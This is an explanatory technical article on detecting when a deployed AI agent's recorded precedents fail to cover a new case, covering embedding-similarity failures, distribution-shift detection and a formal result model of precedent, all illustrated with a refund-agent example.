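# Detecting when a deployed AI agent faces a situation its recorded precedents do not cover

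## What does it mean for an agent to act outside documented precedent?

A deployed agent is an AI system in real use that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. Most current agents are built around a large language model, and many also keep records of their earlier work. A precedent is one of these records. It describes the circumstances of an earlier case and the decision made, and the agent uses it to guide or justify a new decision. An agent's precedents together form its precedent store.

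An agent acts outside documented precedent when no recorded precedent properly supports the action it is about to take. Sometimes this is obvious because the new request resembles nothing on file. It is harder to detect when the agent finds a record that looks right and repeats the old decision, although a fact behind that decision is no longer true. To rule this out, the agent would have to compare everything that bears on its next action: the request, the records, the state of its tools and environment, and the rules in force. In practice, agents usually compare only the text of the request.

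### Where precedents enter the agent's loop

An agent works in a loop: it observes, retrieves records, decides and acts. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, writes the loop in two lines:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first line, the agent receives an input x at step t, such as a user's message or a tool's output, reads relevant records R from its memory M, and chooses an action a in light of its goals g. The policy π is typically a language model together with its prompt. The second line updates the memory with what happened, including the environment's feedback o and any signal of success r. The agent therefore reads precedents before it decides, and its decision becomes a precedent for later steps. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory for a long time.

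Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described case-based reasoning in 1994 as a cycle of four steps. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) lists them as retrieval, reuse, revision and retention. The system finds a similar old case, applies its solution, corrects it where it does not fit, and stores the result.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) built *Memento*, a research agent based on this cycle. It answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. One language model plans and another executes the plan with tools. Memento stores its precedents in a case bank, where each case records the task (state), the plan the agent followed (action) and whether the plan succeeded (reward). The bank includes failures as well as successes, and it stays small because only the final step of each run is stored.

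Memento searches its stored cases by state alone. When it stores a case, a fixed text encoder turns the state into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, while the plan and reward stay in their original form. When a new task arrives, Memento encodes it the same way, ranks the stored cases by their similarity to it, and adds the K closest to the planner's prompt alongside the task.

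Across seven question-answering datasets, retrieving four past cases raised Memento's average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, from 59.9 to 64.5. With thirty-two cases, the score was 63.9. On three datasets with no cases in the case bank, retrieval still added between 4.7 and 9.6 percentage points. A detector that made the agent ignore its records whenever a task looked a little unfamiliar would lose those gains.

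Memento's retrieval rule, though, always returns the K closest cases, no matter how far they are from the new task. Zhou and colleagues also tried a learned retriever, a small neural network that estimates the probability that a case will be a good reference for the new task. It did slightly better than plain similarity (85.4% against 84.9% after five rounds of learning), but it also returns its top K cases whatever their scores. In the successor system, *Memento-Skills* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the retriever can return nothing, in which case the agent can write a new skill. This retriever was also trained on whether a skill would work. On 140 synthetic requests, it ranked the right skill first 60% of the time, against 54% for an ordinary embedding model.

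Memento's basic design is common. The agent in *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) also embeds the current task and ranks past experiences by similarity, with an optional second model to re-rank them. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) encodes the interaction history along with the task description, and its agent can retrieve records once at the start or refresh them as it works. An agent that retrieves only once cannot revise its choice of precedent if it learns something new partway through the task.

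Retrieved records steer an agent quite strongly, according to Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They tested three agents, for hospital records, driving and network security, and found that the more a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more the two outputs resembled each other. They call this pattern experience-following. The hospital agent's accuracy was 16.9% with a fixed set of 100 records, 13.0% when it stored every run, good or bad, and 38.9% when it stored only runs that matched the known correct answer. A close match therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat a decision, even if that decision was wrong or no longer applies.

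### What the similarity score measures

The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an encoder assigns (3, 4) to a stored request about damaged headphones, (4, 3) to a new request about a damaged keyboard, and (4, −3) to a question about a forgotten password.

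The cosine between the headphones and the keyboard is the sum of the products of their matching entries, 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, divided by the product of their lengths. Each has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For the headphones and the password, the sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the cosine is 0. A text at (6, 8) would score exactly 1 against the headphones because it lies in the same direction, and length does not affect the cosine.

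The output is a single number for the whole pair, so if the score is 0.96, the remaining 0.04 could come from a different greeting or a different sum of money. Facts left out of the encoder's input cannot affect the score.

### A refund agent and four new requests

Suppose a refund agent for an online shop has only one relevant precedent on record. A customer who had ordered headphones 12 days earlier asked for a $180 refund because they arrived damaged, and the agent approved it. The shop's policy at the time allowed refunds for damage within 30 days of the order, required a supervisor for anything above $500, and barred payments to any account that the fraud team had placed on hold. The agent now receives four new requests.

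| Case | Request text | What differs from the precedent | Where the difference is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same wording, but $1,800 | The amount is above the supervisor limit | The request itself |
| B | Same wording | The account carries a hold | The account record |
| C | Same wording | Yesterday the shop cut the 30-day window to 10 days | The policy in force |
| D | Quite different words | Nothing in the facts | Nowhere |

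The precedent supports an immediate approval only in case D. Cases B and C repeat the old request word for word, so a fixed encoder gives them the same embedding as the precedent and a cosine similarity of exactly 1. A better encoder would not help with these two, because the deciding fact is not in the text. In case A the text does contain the deciding fact, as one extra digit and a comma, but how much this changes the embedding is an empirical question. Case D may well get the lowest similarity score of the four.

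Here the shop's written policy determines which differences between cases matter. Without such a rule, deciding whether a precedent covers a new case requires a separate formal test.

### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the reference data and the process that produces current data. Data from a different process are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates two forms of distribution shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while P(Y|X), the right answer Y for a given input X, stays the same. For example, if the shop opens in a new country and receives hundreds of requests phrased like case D, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct decision for each request does not.

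In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. Case C is an example, because the same request should be approved on Monday and refused on Tuesday. Tamang and colleagues point out that this can happen while P(X) stays the same. Customers do not start writing differently on the day a shop changes its policy, so no statistic of the incoming requests would detect the shift.

The environment's response to an agent's actions can also change. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, contrast a robot that moves from day to night, where only the observations differ, with a vehicle whose tyres have lost grip, where the same steering has a different effect. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example from traffic signals, where the same number of vehicles in each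 lane can precede a quite different flow over the next few minutes. For the refund agent, suppose an update makes the payment tool queue refunds that it used to pay at once. If the agent sees no confirmation and calls the tool again, it issues the refund twice.

The vocabulary is not settled. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" to mean changed labels when discussing classifiers but changed dynamics when discussing acting agents, so the definitions are a safer guide than the terms.

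Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a fuller scheme for agents. They split one step of interaction into five parts, each of which can change separately:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o|s) · p(a|s, o) · p(s′|s, a) · p(r|s, a, s′)

For the refund agent, the initial state s is the actual order and account behind a request, and the observation o is whatever part of them reaches the agent. The action term a covers how the model runs, which can change if an engineer moves the model to cheaper hardware with lower numerical precision. The next state s′ depends on what the tools do. The reward r, which is the term that changes in Case C, depends on what counts as a correct outcome.

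Wibowo and colleagues also show how a shift can go unnoticed. A robot starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera image is now mirrored, so the robot still sees "left" 70% of the time. Both the starting probability and the camera have changed, but the observations are statistically identical until the robot moves and the image moves the wrong way. They write that using observed data to identify which part changed is still an open problem.

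Case B can occur without a distribution shift. If one account in two hundred has always carried a hold, the process that produces requests has not changed, and the agent has met a case whose deciding fact it did not look up. A detector of distribution shift could therefore work perfectly and still not flag this case.

### Rare, new, shifted and harmful

People often confuse four judgements about an unusual case. The case is rare if the usual process seldom produces it, new if no recorded precedent resembles it, shifted if a different process produced it, and harmful if the agent will do damage by following its precedents.

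A request can easily have some of these properties without the others. The shop may see an $1,800 claim once a month, every month, which makes case A rare without any shift. Case D has new wording but does no harm. Harm can also occur without the other three. If the agent once approved a common type of request by mistake and recorded it as a success, every later request of that type is frequent, familiar and unshifted, and the agent gets it wrong.

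Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, make a similar distinction for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the operating conditions that the designers declared. Another checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a third checks whether the model is likely to be wrong on it. Drawing on earlier work, they stress that a model can succeed on images unlike its training data and fail on images that resemble it. Confusing these questions can cause false alarms. According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), existing shift detectors raise them when the data have changed but the model's performance has not suffered.

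It also matters whether the detector judges one case or a stream. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames the single-case problem as a statistical test with one observation. The test computes a score for the input and rejects the hypothesis that it came from the reference distribution if the score falls below a threshold. With a stream, evidence can build up over time. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) define a shift as harmful once the model's expected loss, averaged over all time steps since deployment, exceeds the loss under normal conditions by more than a fixed tolerance.

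Case B needs a single-case check, because the money is gone by the time one wrong payment shows up in an average. Case C affects every request for an order between 11 and 30 days old, so a stream monitor fed by audits or complaints would eventually catch it, but the agent would pay wrong refunds until then.

### Measuring a detector

Work on detection often uses three measures, which the refund agent can illustrate. Let the detector's score be 1 minus the request's cosine similarity to the precedent, so that a higher score means a less familiar request. Suppose case A scores 0.03, B and C score 0, and D scores 0.20. Suppose also that a fifth request repeats the precedent exactly, in the same circumstances, and scores 0. The detector should flag A, B and C and pass D and the fifth request.

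AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random shifted case above a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the shifted cases are the ones the precedent fails to cover. Three cases to flag and two to pass make six pairs. A, B and C all score below D. A scores above the plain repeat, while B and C tie with it, and each tie counts as half a win. That makes 2 wins out of 6, an AUROC of 0.33, which is below chance. A detector that checked the amount, the hold and the policy date would score 1 on the same five requests, but only because its designer already knew which facts to check.

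The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary cases that a detector flags, and it depends on the threshold. If the similarity detector flags everything above 0.10, it flags only D, which is one of the two ordinary cases. Its false-positive rate is then one in two, and it misses all three real problems.

Hodge and colleagues recommend that a safety requirement state both the false-positive rate and the share of true cases the detector must catch. Even with both rates stated, the number of mistaken flags depends on the volume of ordinary traffic. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 requests a day, of which five lack a valid precedent, and a detector catches 80% of those at a false-positive rate of 1%. It raises about 14 flags a day, ten of them mistaken.

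Detection delay is the time or number of observations between the start of a shift and the alarm. Suppose the shop shortens its refund window at the start of Tuesday and a monitor raises the alarm at noon on Thursday. The delay is two and a half days, or 2,500 requests. If 8% of those requests concern orders between 11 and 30 days old, by then the agent has approved about 200 refunds that the new policy forbids. A lower alarm threshold would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues handle this trade-off by capping the probability of ever raising a false alarm, then comparing monitors by their average time to a correct alarm. Detection delay means little for case B, because a check on the hold is useful only just before the agent issues that one payment.

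## Why can a new situation look familiar to an embedding?

Cosine similarity can miss a decisive change in circumstances for three reasons. The change may appear in the text but barely move the embedding, like the extra digit in case A. It may affect a few of the embedding's entries but be outweighed by hundreds of others that reflect topic and style. Or the text may never mention it, as in cases B and C. A better encoder can help with the first problem, and a better way of reading the embedding can help with the second.

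### Small edits and large rewrites

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but when they rephrase one, they replace nearly all of its words. So in the cases that a precedent check most needs to tell apart, similar wording often goes with a different decision.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example in which the encoder gte-base scored the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" at a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a close paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. Cao then tested ten encoders on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Where people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the eight newer encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. Where people had rated them as only roughly equivalent, a sentence was closer to its negation than to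 its partner in about half the cases. Adding "not" to a sentence does change its embedding, but only about as much as a modest change of detail does.

### An audit of similarity checks

Software for agents uses cosine thresholds in many places. A semantic cache reuses an old answer when a new question is similar enough, and a drift guard checks that a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a group of these checks with a corpus built on a 2 × 2 design. Each original sentence has variants with the same or the opposite decision, in close or distant wording. For the refund agent, variants of "Approve the refund for the damaged headphones" might look like this:

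| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Approve the refund for the broken headphones | The headset arrived in pieces, so pay the money back |
| Opposite decision | Refuse the refund for the damaged headphones | The headset arrived in pieces, but pay nothing back |

This lets the decision vary while the wording stays roughly constant, and vice versa. The two tasks in the corpus are telling whether two hypotheses are distinct and telling whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Each task has ten originals, so each cell holds ten pairs per task, for 80 pairs in all. Frias ran nine encoder configurations based on seven models.

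All nine configurations separated close wording from distant wording almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1. When wording similarity was held constant, their AUROC for separating same decisions from opposite ones ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The audited production system's configuration scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, which is about chance.

The encoders score far worse without the control for wording. Frias also compared only the close-worded reversals with the distant-worded agreements, which is roughly what people produce when they write test cases by hand. AUROC was then 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, meaning that every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every agreement did. Some of the reputation embeddings have for ignoring negation may come from tests built this way. A deployed agent still faces the problem,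 though, because the requests it receives follow the same pattern.

The production drift guard was meant to raise an alarm when the cosine similarity between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 edits that changed the meaning of an instruction, and it caught none of them. One edit changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, yet the pair scored 0.9608. The guard also passed all 15 faithful rewrites.

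Fifty-six edits is a small sample, but the result of zero doesn't depend much on the sample size, because the lowest cosine among the edits was 0.832, far from the threshold. Moving the threshold would not have made the guard effective either. Even with a threshold chosen on the test data itself, its balanced accuracy was at most 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad edits caught and the share of good ones passed, so a guard that passes everything gets 0.5.

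The edits came from two corpora, one written within the project and one written in a separate session without access to the project's texts or code. The results by type of edit were:

| Type of edit | AUROC, project corpus | AUROC, separate corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

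Embeddings scored close to chance on negation, the usual example. They scored much worse than chance on changed quantities, like the step from $180 to $1,800 in case A, because a faithful rewrite changes more words than a new number does. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) argues that how today's text encoders handle numbers matters more than it did for older word embeddings, since so many retrieval systems now depend on these encoders.

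Frias tried three repairs. The first swapped in the encoder that had done best in the audit, which gave an AUROC of 0.485 on the project corpus and 0.433 on the separate one, both below the chance level of 0.5. The second, which Frias had predicted would work, combined the cosine with a measure of word overlap so that the guard could allow for close wording. It scored 0.750 on the project corpus and 0.533 on the separate one. The third used a model that reads both sentences together and labels them as agreeing or contradicting, and its AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.533.

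The overlap repair failed because it relied on a link between wording and meaning that changed when the texts came from a different writing session. Faithful rewrites shared between 11% and 50% of their distinct words with the original in the project corpus, but between 6% and 79% in the separate corpus. A team that tested the repair only on its own examples would have deployed a method that performed close to chance.

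In the same audit, however, the two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, separated total reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90 across the two tasks when wording was matched. Some embeddings therefore contain at least part of the information a detector needs. Using that information with a fixed threshold is harder, because the best threshold moved by a median of 0.26 in cosine between close-worded and distant-worded pairs, and the type of pair is not known in production.

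These numbers are rough. The best AUROC, 0.900, has a 95% confidence interval from 0.73 to 1. One annotator labelled the pairs, one language model generated the corpora, and only one deployed system went through the full audit. I would trust the general findings that wording dominates, encoders differ a lot, and repairs need testing on someone else's text more than any single figure.

### Encoders trained on negation

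Training can make encoders more sensitive to reversals in meaning. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had a language model write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences. They then trained a common encoder, MPNet, to embed each sentence closer to its hedged version ("I will probably go to school") and farther from its negated one ("I will not go to school").

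Training has a large effect on single pairs. It lowered the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" from 0.81 to 0.39, and raised the cosine between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" from 0.78 to 0.85.

One of their benchmarks, NevIR, gives the encoder two questions that differ by a negation, along with a matching document for each, and counts a success only if the encoder ranks the documents correctly for both questions. Random ranking succeeds 25% of the time. An encoder that ignored the negation would rank the documents in the same order both times and always get one question wrong, which helps explain why the original MPNet scored only 8.1%. The retrained version reached 40.6%, so it still fails on more than half the pairs.

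The training also lowered the retrieval score from 43.1 to 35.8, though the average over 56 general datasets fell only slightly, from 58.8 to 57.1. Finding candidate precedents is a retrieval task, so a sensible design would search with an ordinary encoder and use a negation-aware one only to check the results.

The gains may not carry over to the edits that did worst in the audit. The training pulls a sentence towards its hedged version, so it could make "staff must check the account" and "staff should check the account" look more alike than before. Hedging can turn an instruction from a rule into a suggestion, though it is harmless when the question is whether two sentences agree about the facts.

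### When other dimensions outweigh the decisive one

An embedding can record a fact perfectly even though the fact barely affects the cosine. Suppose an encoder gives a stored request 100 entries, all equal to 1, and the last entry records whether the request is for or against a refund. A new request that differs only in that last entry, which is now −1, has a cosine of (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98 with the stored one. A paraphrase that keeps the last entry but flips ten style entries to −1 has a cosine of (90 − 10)/100 = 0.80. The request with the opposite refund position therefore ranks as more similar than the paraphrase, even though the last entry alone is enough to tell them apart without error.

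If we keep the same encoder but multiply the last entry of every embedding by 10, the reversal's cosine becomes (99 − 100)/199, or about −0.01, and the paraphrase's becomes (79 + 100)/199, or about 0.90.

Cao applied this idea to real encoders. The method takes a set of triples, each with a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation. For each dimension k, it subtracts the dimension's contribution to the sentence's cosine with the negation from its contribution to the cosine with the paraphrase, then averages this difference over the triples to get v̄ₖ. It weights each dimension in proportion to exp(a·v̄ₖ), so a larger a puts more emphasis on the dimensions that react to negation.

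On a benchmark that mixes negation with antonyms and offers three candidate paraphrases per item, eight encoders averaged 59.2% correct with their original embeddings. Re-weighting the embeddings, using weights learned from 200 training items, raised that to 73.7%. Three larger encoders based on language models improved from 65.1% to 77.0%. Since the encoders did not change, the extra accuracy must come from information already in the embeddings. The information needed to correct the remaining errors may be missing from the embeddings or stored in a form that simple weights cannot extract.

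Encoders that place images and text in the same space show a similar effect. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, in *Similarity Is Not Logic*. Given a query for an object, CLIP scored an image with the object above an image without it 88% of the time. Adding "no" to the query barely changed the ranking, so CLIP scored the image without the object higher only about 11% of the time.

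They split the embedding of a query, t, into two parts:

t = t_span + t_⊥

The first part is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the objects named in the query. The second is the remainder, which carries words such as "no". For simple negations, the remainder pointed in the right direction but was too small to affect the ranking. When Alshehri and colleagues multiplied it by increasingly large factors, accuracy rose from 12% to 66%. For queries of the form "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed in the wrong direction, so making it larger did not help.

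Fine-tuning helped little. Five versions of CLIP trained for negation or for combinations of concepts scored between 9% and 19% on the same test. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues that this is because the usual training method never pushes a text embedding towards the negative weight it would need to reject a concept. Alshehri and colleagues reached 88.7% by moving the logic out of the embedding. They used the unmodified encoder to estimate the probability p that the object was present, then scored the negated query as 1 − p. Similarly, a refund agent could extract the amount from a request and compare it with the limit as a number.

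### Facts that never reached the text

None of this helps with cases B and C, where the request does not mention the account hold or the shorter refund window.

Adding the missing facts to the text before embedding it, such as the account's status and the policy date, helps, but it turns the problem into one of the other two. A change from "hold: none" to "hold: active" is one word in a long request, and edits of that kind moved the embedding least in the audit. Once the system has the account's status, it may as well compare that field directly.

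A fact can also be missing because a tool returned something else in its place. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested tool-using language-model agents with two kinds of fault. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, and a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also treated the result as a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded. These agents could read the whole conversation and reason about it. An embedding of the same text provides less evidence of a fault, since a wrong account balance looks much like a right one.

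### Distance answers a different question

Besides comparing a new case with one precedent, embedding distance can be used to detect distribution shift in general, by flagging any input that lies far from all the reference data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a mistake in principle, because such a detector measures whether an input's features are unusual, while its user wants to know whether the input came from a different distribution.

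The evidence comes mostly from image classifiers, whose internal features play the same role as an embedding. In one experiment, a classifier trained on photographs of cats, trucks and airplanes reached 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Features that distinguish cats from vehicles fit dogs almost as well, so the dogs landed among the cats. The detector meant to flag the dogs as unfamiliar used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the nearest class while allowing for the spread of the data in each direction. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

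The classifier worked well at its task, which never required it to represent how dogs differ from cats. Text encoders may have a similar limitation. If training rewards an encoder for placing refund requests near each other, that training may do little to separate a $180 request from a $1,800 one.

Li and colleagues then measured how much a better distance could help. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and three collections of images from outside it. For each combination they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that had labelled examples of both the ordinary and the outside features. No real detector has the outside examples in advance. Even the oracle could not completely separate the two groups on the harder collections, and Li and colleagues treat its remaining error as irreducible. With the largest model they tried, trained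 on images from across the internet, this error was still above 5% on a hard collection. "Irreducible" may be slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

The ordinary detector did much worse than the oracle, and irrelevant dimensions accounted for much of the gap. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished the outside images, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions depended on the shift, and those that best distinguished one collection made the detector worse at spotting the other two. Re-weighting for negation works because its user already knows that negation matters, whereas the user of a general novelty detector doesn't know in advance which differences will matter.

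A perfect model of the ordinary data would not solve this either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is out-of-distribution depends on the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and a model of the reference data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement. Suppose ordinary values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and shifted values have mean 2 and the same spread. A detector that knows the ordinary distribution exactly will flag values far from 0 in either direction, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector that just flags high values gets about 0.92. The second rule is better, but only someone who knows which way the shift goes would choose it.

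Another approach is to train a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". In one test, this worked when the examples in that class resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. A model trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as outsiders but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

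*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) largely supports this argument. Across 19 test settings with documents, text and images, a classifier that had labels for the shifted cases detected them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1. Detectors fitted only on ordinary data did worse, and an elaborate new detector did not meaningfully improve on plain embedding distance.

Balachandran also found that some apparent failures come from the benchmark. In one test of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The supposedly unfamiliar class had been used to train the model and fit the detector, so the detector was right to score it as familiar. Removing the class from the training data and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. A precedent store can develop the same fault. If the refund agent's mistaken approvals from after the policy change are stored as new precedents,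 a detector fitted on the updated store will treat them as normal.

*Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that distance methods easily detect images that are very different from familiar ones but are less accurate on similar images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) collects out-of-distribution images from ImageNet's validation set. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, every conventional classifier and detector it tested also accepted most of the out-of-distribution ones. An outdated precedent is usually hard to detect for the same reason, because the agent retrieved it for its similarity to the current situation.

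### What the retrieval theorem proves

There is also a mathematical result about the limits of embeddings, and people could easily take it to explain more than it does. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a system with n documents and one embedding for each document and query. They require that for every possible group of k documents, some query scores all k above all the others, by a gap of at least 2γ. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

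d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups.

The proof compares volumes. Each group needs its own query vector, and the required gap forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around them therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. The larger ball has (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ times the volume of each small one, so there can be at most that many groups.

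For a million documents and γ = 0.1, groups of 10 need at least 52 dimensions and groups of 100 need at least 425. Weller and colleagues tested real encoders by writing 50,000 short profiles of people and asking questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with exactly two right answers. Leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the right profiles in their top 100 results.

Later work suggests that dimension is not the main obstacle. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that the number of dimensions needed for nearly the best possible gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept the document embeddings fixed and searched directly for the best query vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, they found vectors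 that retrieved at least 95% of the right documents. Trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than half of the right documents, and often retrieved less than a quarter.

On the dataset of personal profiles, one encoder learned its training questions perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right answers to new questions. A model that keeps a separate embedding for each token found 99.8%. So the embedding space has plenty of room, and the difficulty is learning where in it to place a query. This fits the evidence on negation and quantities, where the problem was also how the encoder responded to the text.

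The theorem does not address novelty, because it assumes that every query has k right answers and so excludes the case where no precedent applies. It also does not identify which groups of documents an encoder will fail to retrieve, or cover systems that are allowed some mistakes. For an agent that needs a single precedent, k is 1, and the bound for a million records is only six dimensions.

### Where embeddings do help

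Embeddings are much better at showing a change of subject, especially over many texts. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe a method that some of them had run for 18 months in a commercial monitoring product. It groups the embeddings from a reference period into clusters and records the share of texts in each. It then assigns each new text to the nearest cluster and compares the new shares with the original ones using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap at all.

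Suppose half of the shop's messages used to be about refunds, 30% about deliveries and 20% about passwords, and this week the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The divergence is about 0.10 bits, and a monitor could raise an alarm if ordinary weeks stay well below that. Gupta and colleagues deliberately changed the mix of topics in newsgroup posts and online comments, and found that embeddings from general-purpose models tracked the change well. Most of the benefit came with six to ten clusters, so the method does not need many.

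Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, use embeddings on a smaller scale. They measure how the embedding changes from one sentence to the next and compare this with the changes that follow similar sentences in a reference corpus. In a test on US federal regulations, a small language model answered questions without being given the relevant text. The average deviation was 1.23 for answers that the regulations supported and 1.58 for answers that they contradicted. Many individual answers could still be misclassified despite this difference in averages, and the system has an "unsure" category for scores in the middle.

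Both methods could usefully warn a refund agent, for instance if customers started asking about a product line the shop had never sold. They are less suited to case A. If a tenth of refund requests rose from $180 to $1,800, most of those requests would probably stay in the refund cluster, and the shares would hardly change.

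## When does a recorded precedent cover a new case?

A $20 refund request and an $1,800 request both differ from a precedent that approved a $180 refund, but only the larger one needs a new decision. Cosine similarity cannot express this because it measures how much two requests differ, not which has the stronger claim. Lawyers use a fortiori reasoning for this problem. If a customer with a weaker claim got a refund, a customer with a stronger claim should get one too.

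The philosopher John Horty turned this idea into a formal theory called the result model of precedent. It first covered yes-or-no facts, and in 2019 Horty extended it to facts that come in degrees. The definitions below follow *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* by van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), who also wrote software that checks them.

### The result model

A dimension is a relevant fact whose possible values are ordered by how strongly they favour one of two outcomes. Suppose the refund agent uses two dimensions, the amount and the number of days since the order. On both, lower values favour approval and higher values favour refusal. The model uses only these directions, so nobody has to decide how many dollars a day of delay is worth.

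A new case F has a value F(d) on each dimension d. A precedent consists of a set of values G and an outcome s. The new case is at least as strong for s as the precedent if

G(d) ≤ₛ F(d) for every dimension d

where ≤ₛ means "favours s no more than". The precedent store forces outcome s if it contains at least one precedent with that outcome for which the condition holds. If it forces neither outcome, the case is unforced.

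Suppose the store holds two precedents. The shop approved $180 at 12 days and refused $900 at 60 days.

| New request | At least as strong for approval as $180 at 12 days? | At least as strong for refusal as $900 at 60 days? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 at 5 days | Yes, smaller and earlier | No | Forced to approval |
| $1,800 at 70 days | No | Yes, larger and later | Forced to refusal |
| $150 at 40 days | No, it is later | No, it is smaller and earlier | Unforced |

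In the third request, the amount is better for the customer than in the approved case, but the delay is worse. The result model has no way to weigh one difference against the other, so neither precedent decides the request. A court in this position may decide either way. A deployed agent can flag the request as novel and pass it to a person.

Coverage does not depend on how close a new case is to the precedent. The approved precedent covers a $1 claim on day 1, though the two are far apart, but does not cover a $180 claim on day 13, which is one day too late. The test also gives the right results for refund cases A and D from earlier. Case A, for $1,800 at 12 days, is unforced, and case D is forced to approval however the customer words it, as long as the system reads the amount and date correctly.

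### How often the flag goes up

With only two precedents, the agent would stop for a large share of its requests. That share should fall as people decide the flagged cases. For example, if a supervisor approves $150 at 40 days, that decision becomes a precedent and forces approval for $100 at 30 days. The Dutch national police have used the model in roughly this way to help staff classify fraudulent web shops.

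Some stores of precedents can never cover every case. Suppose the shop considers the customer's number of past orders instead of the number of days, and more orders favour approval. A customer could then have one more past order than anyone the shop has refused and ask for one dollar more than the shop has ever paid. No refusal covers this customer, because the order history is too good, and no approval does, because the amount is too high. Such a customer is always possible because the number of precedents is finite. Van Woerkom and colleagues give a proof of the same form, using a person's age and number of earlier offences. Capping one of the two dimensions can remove the problem.

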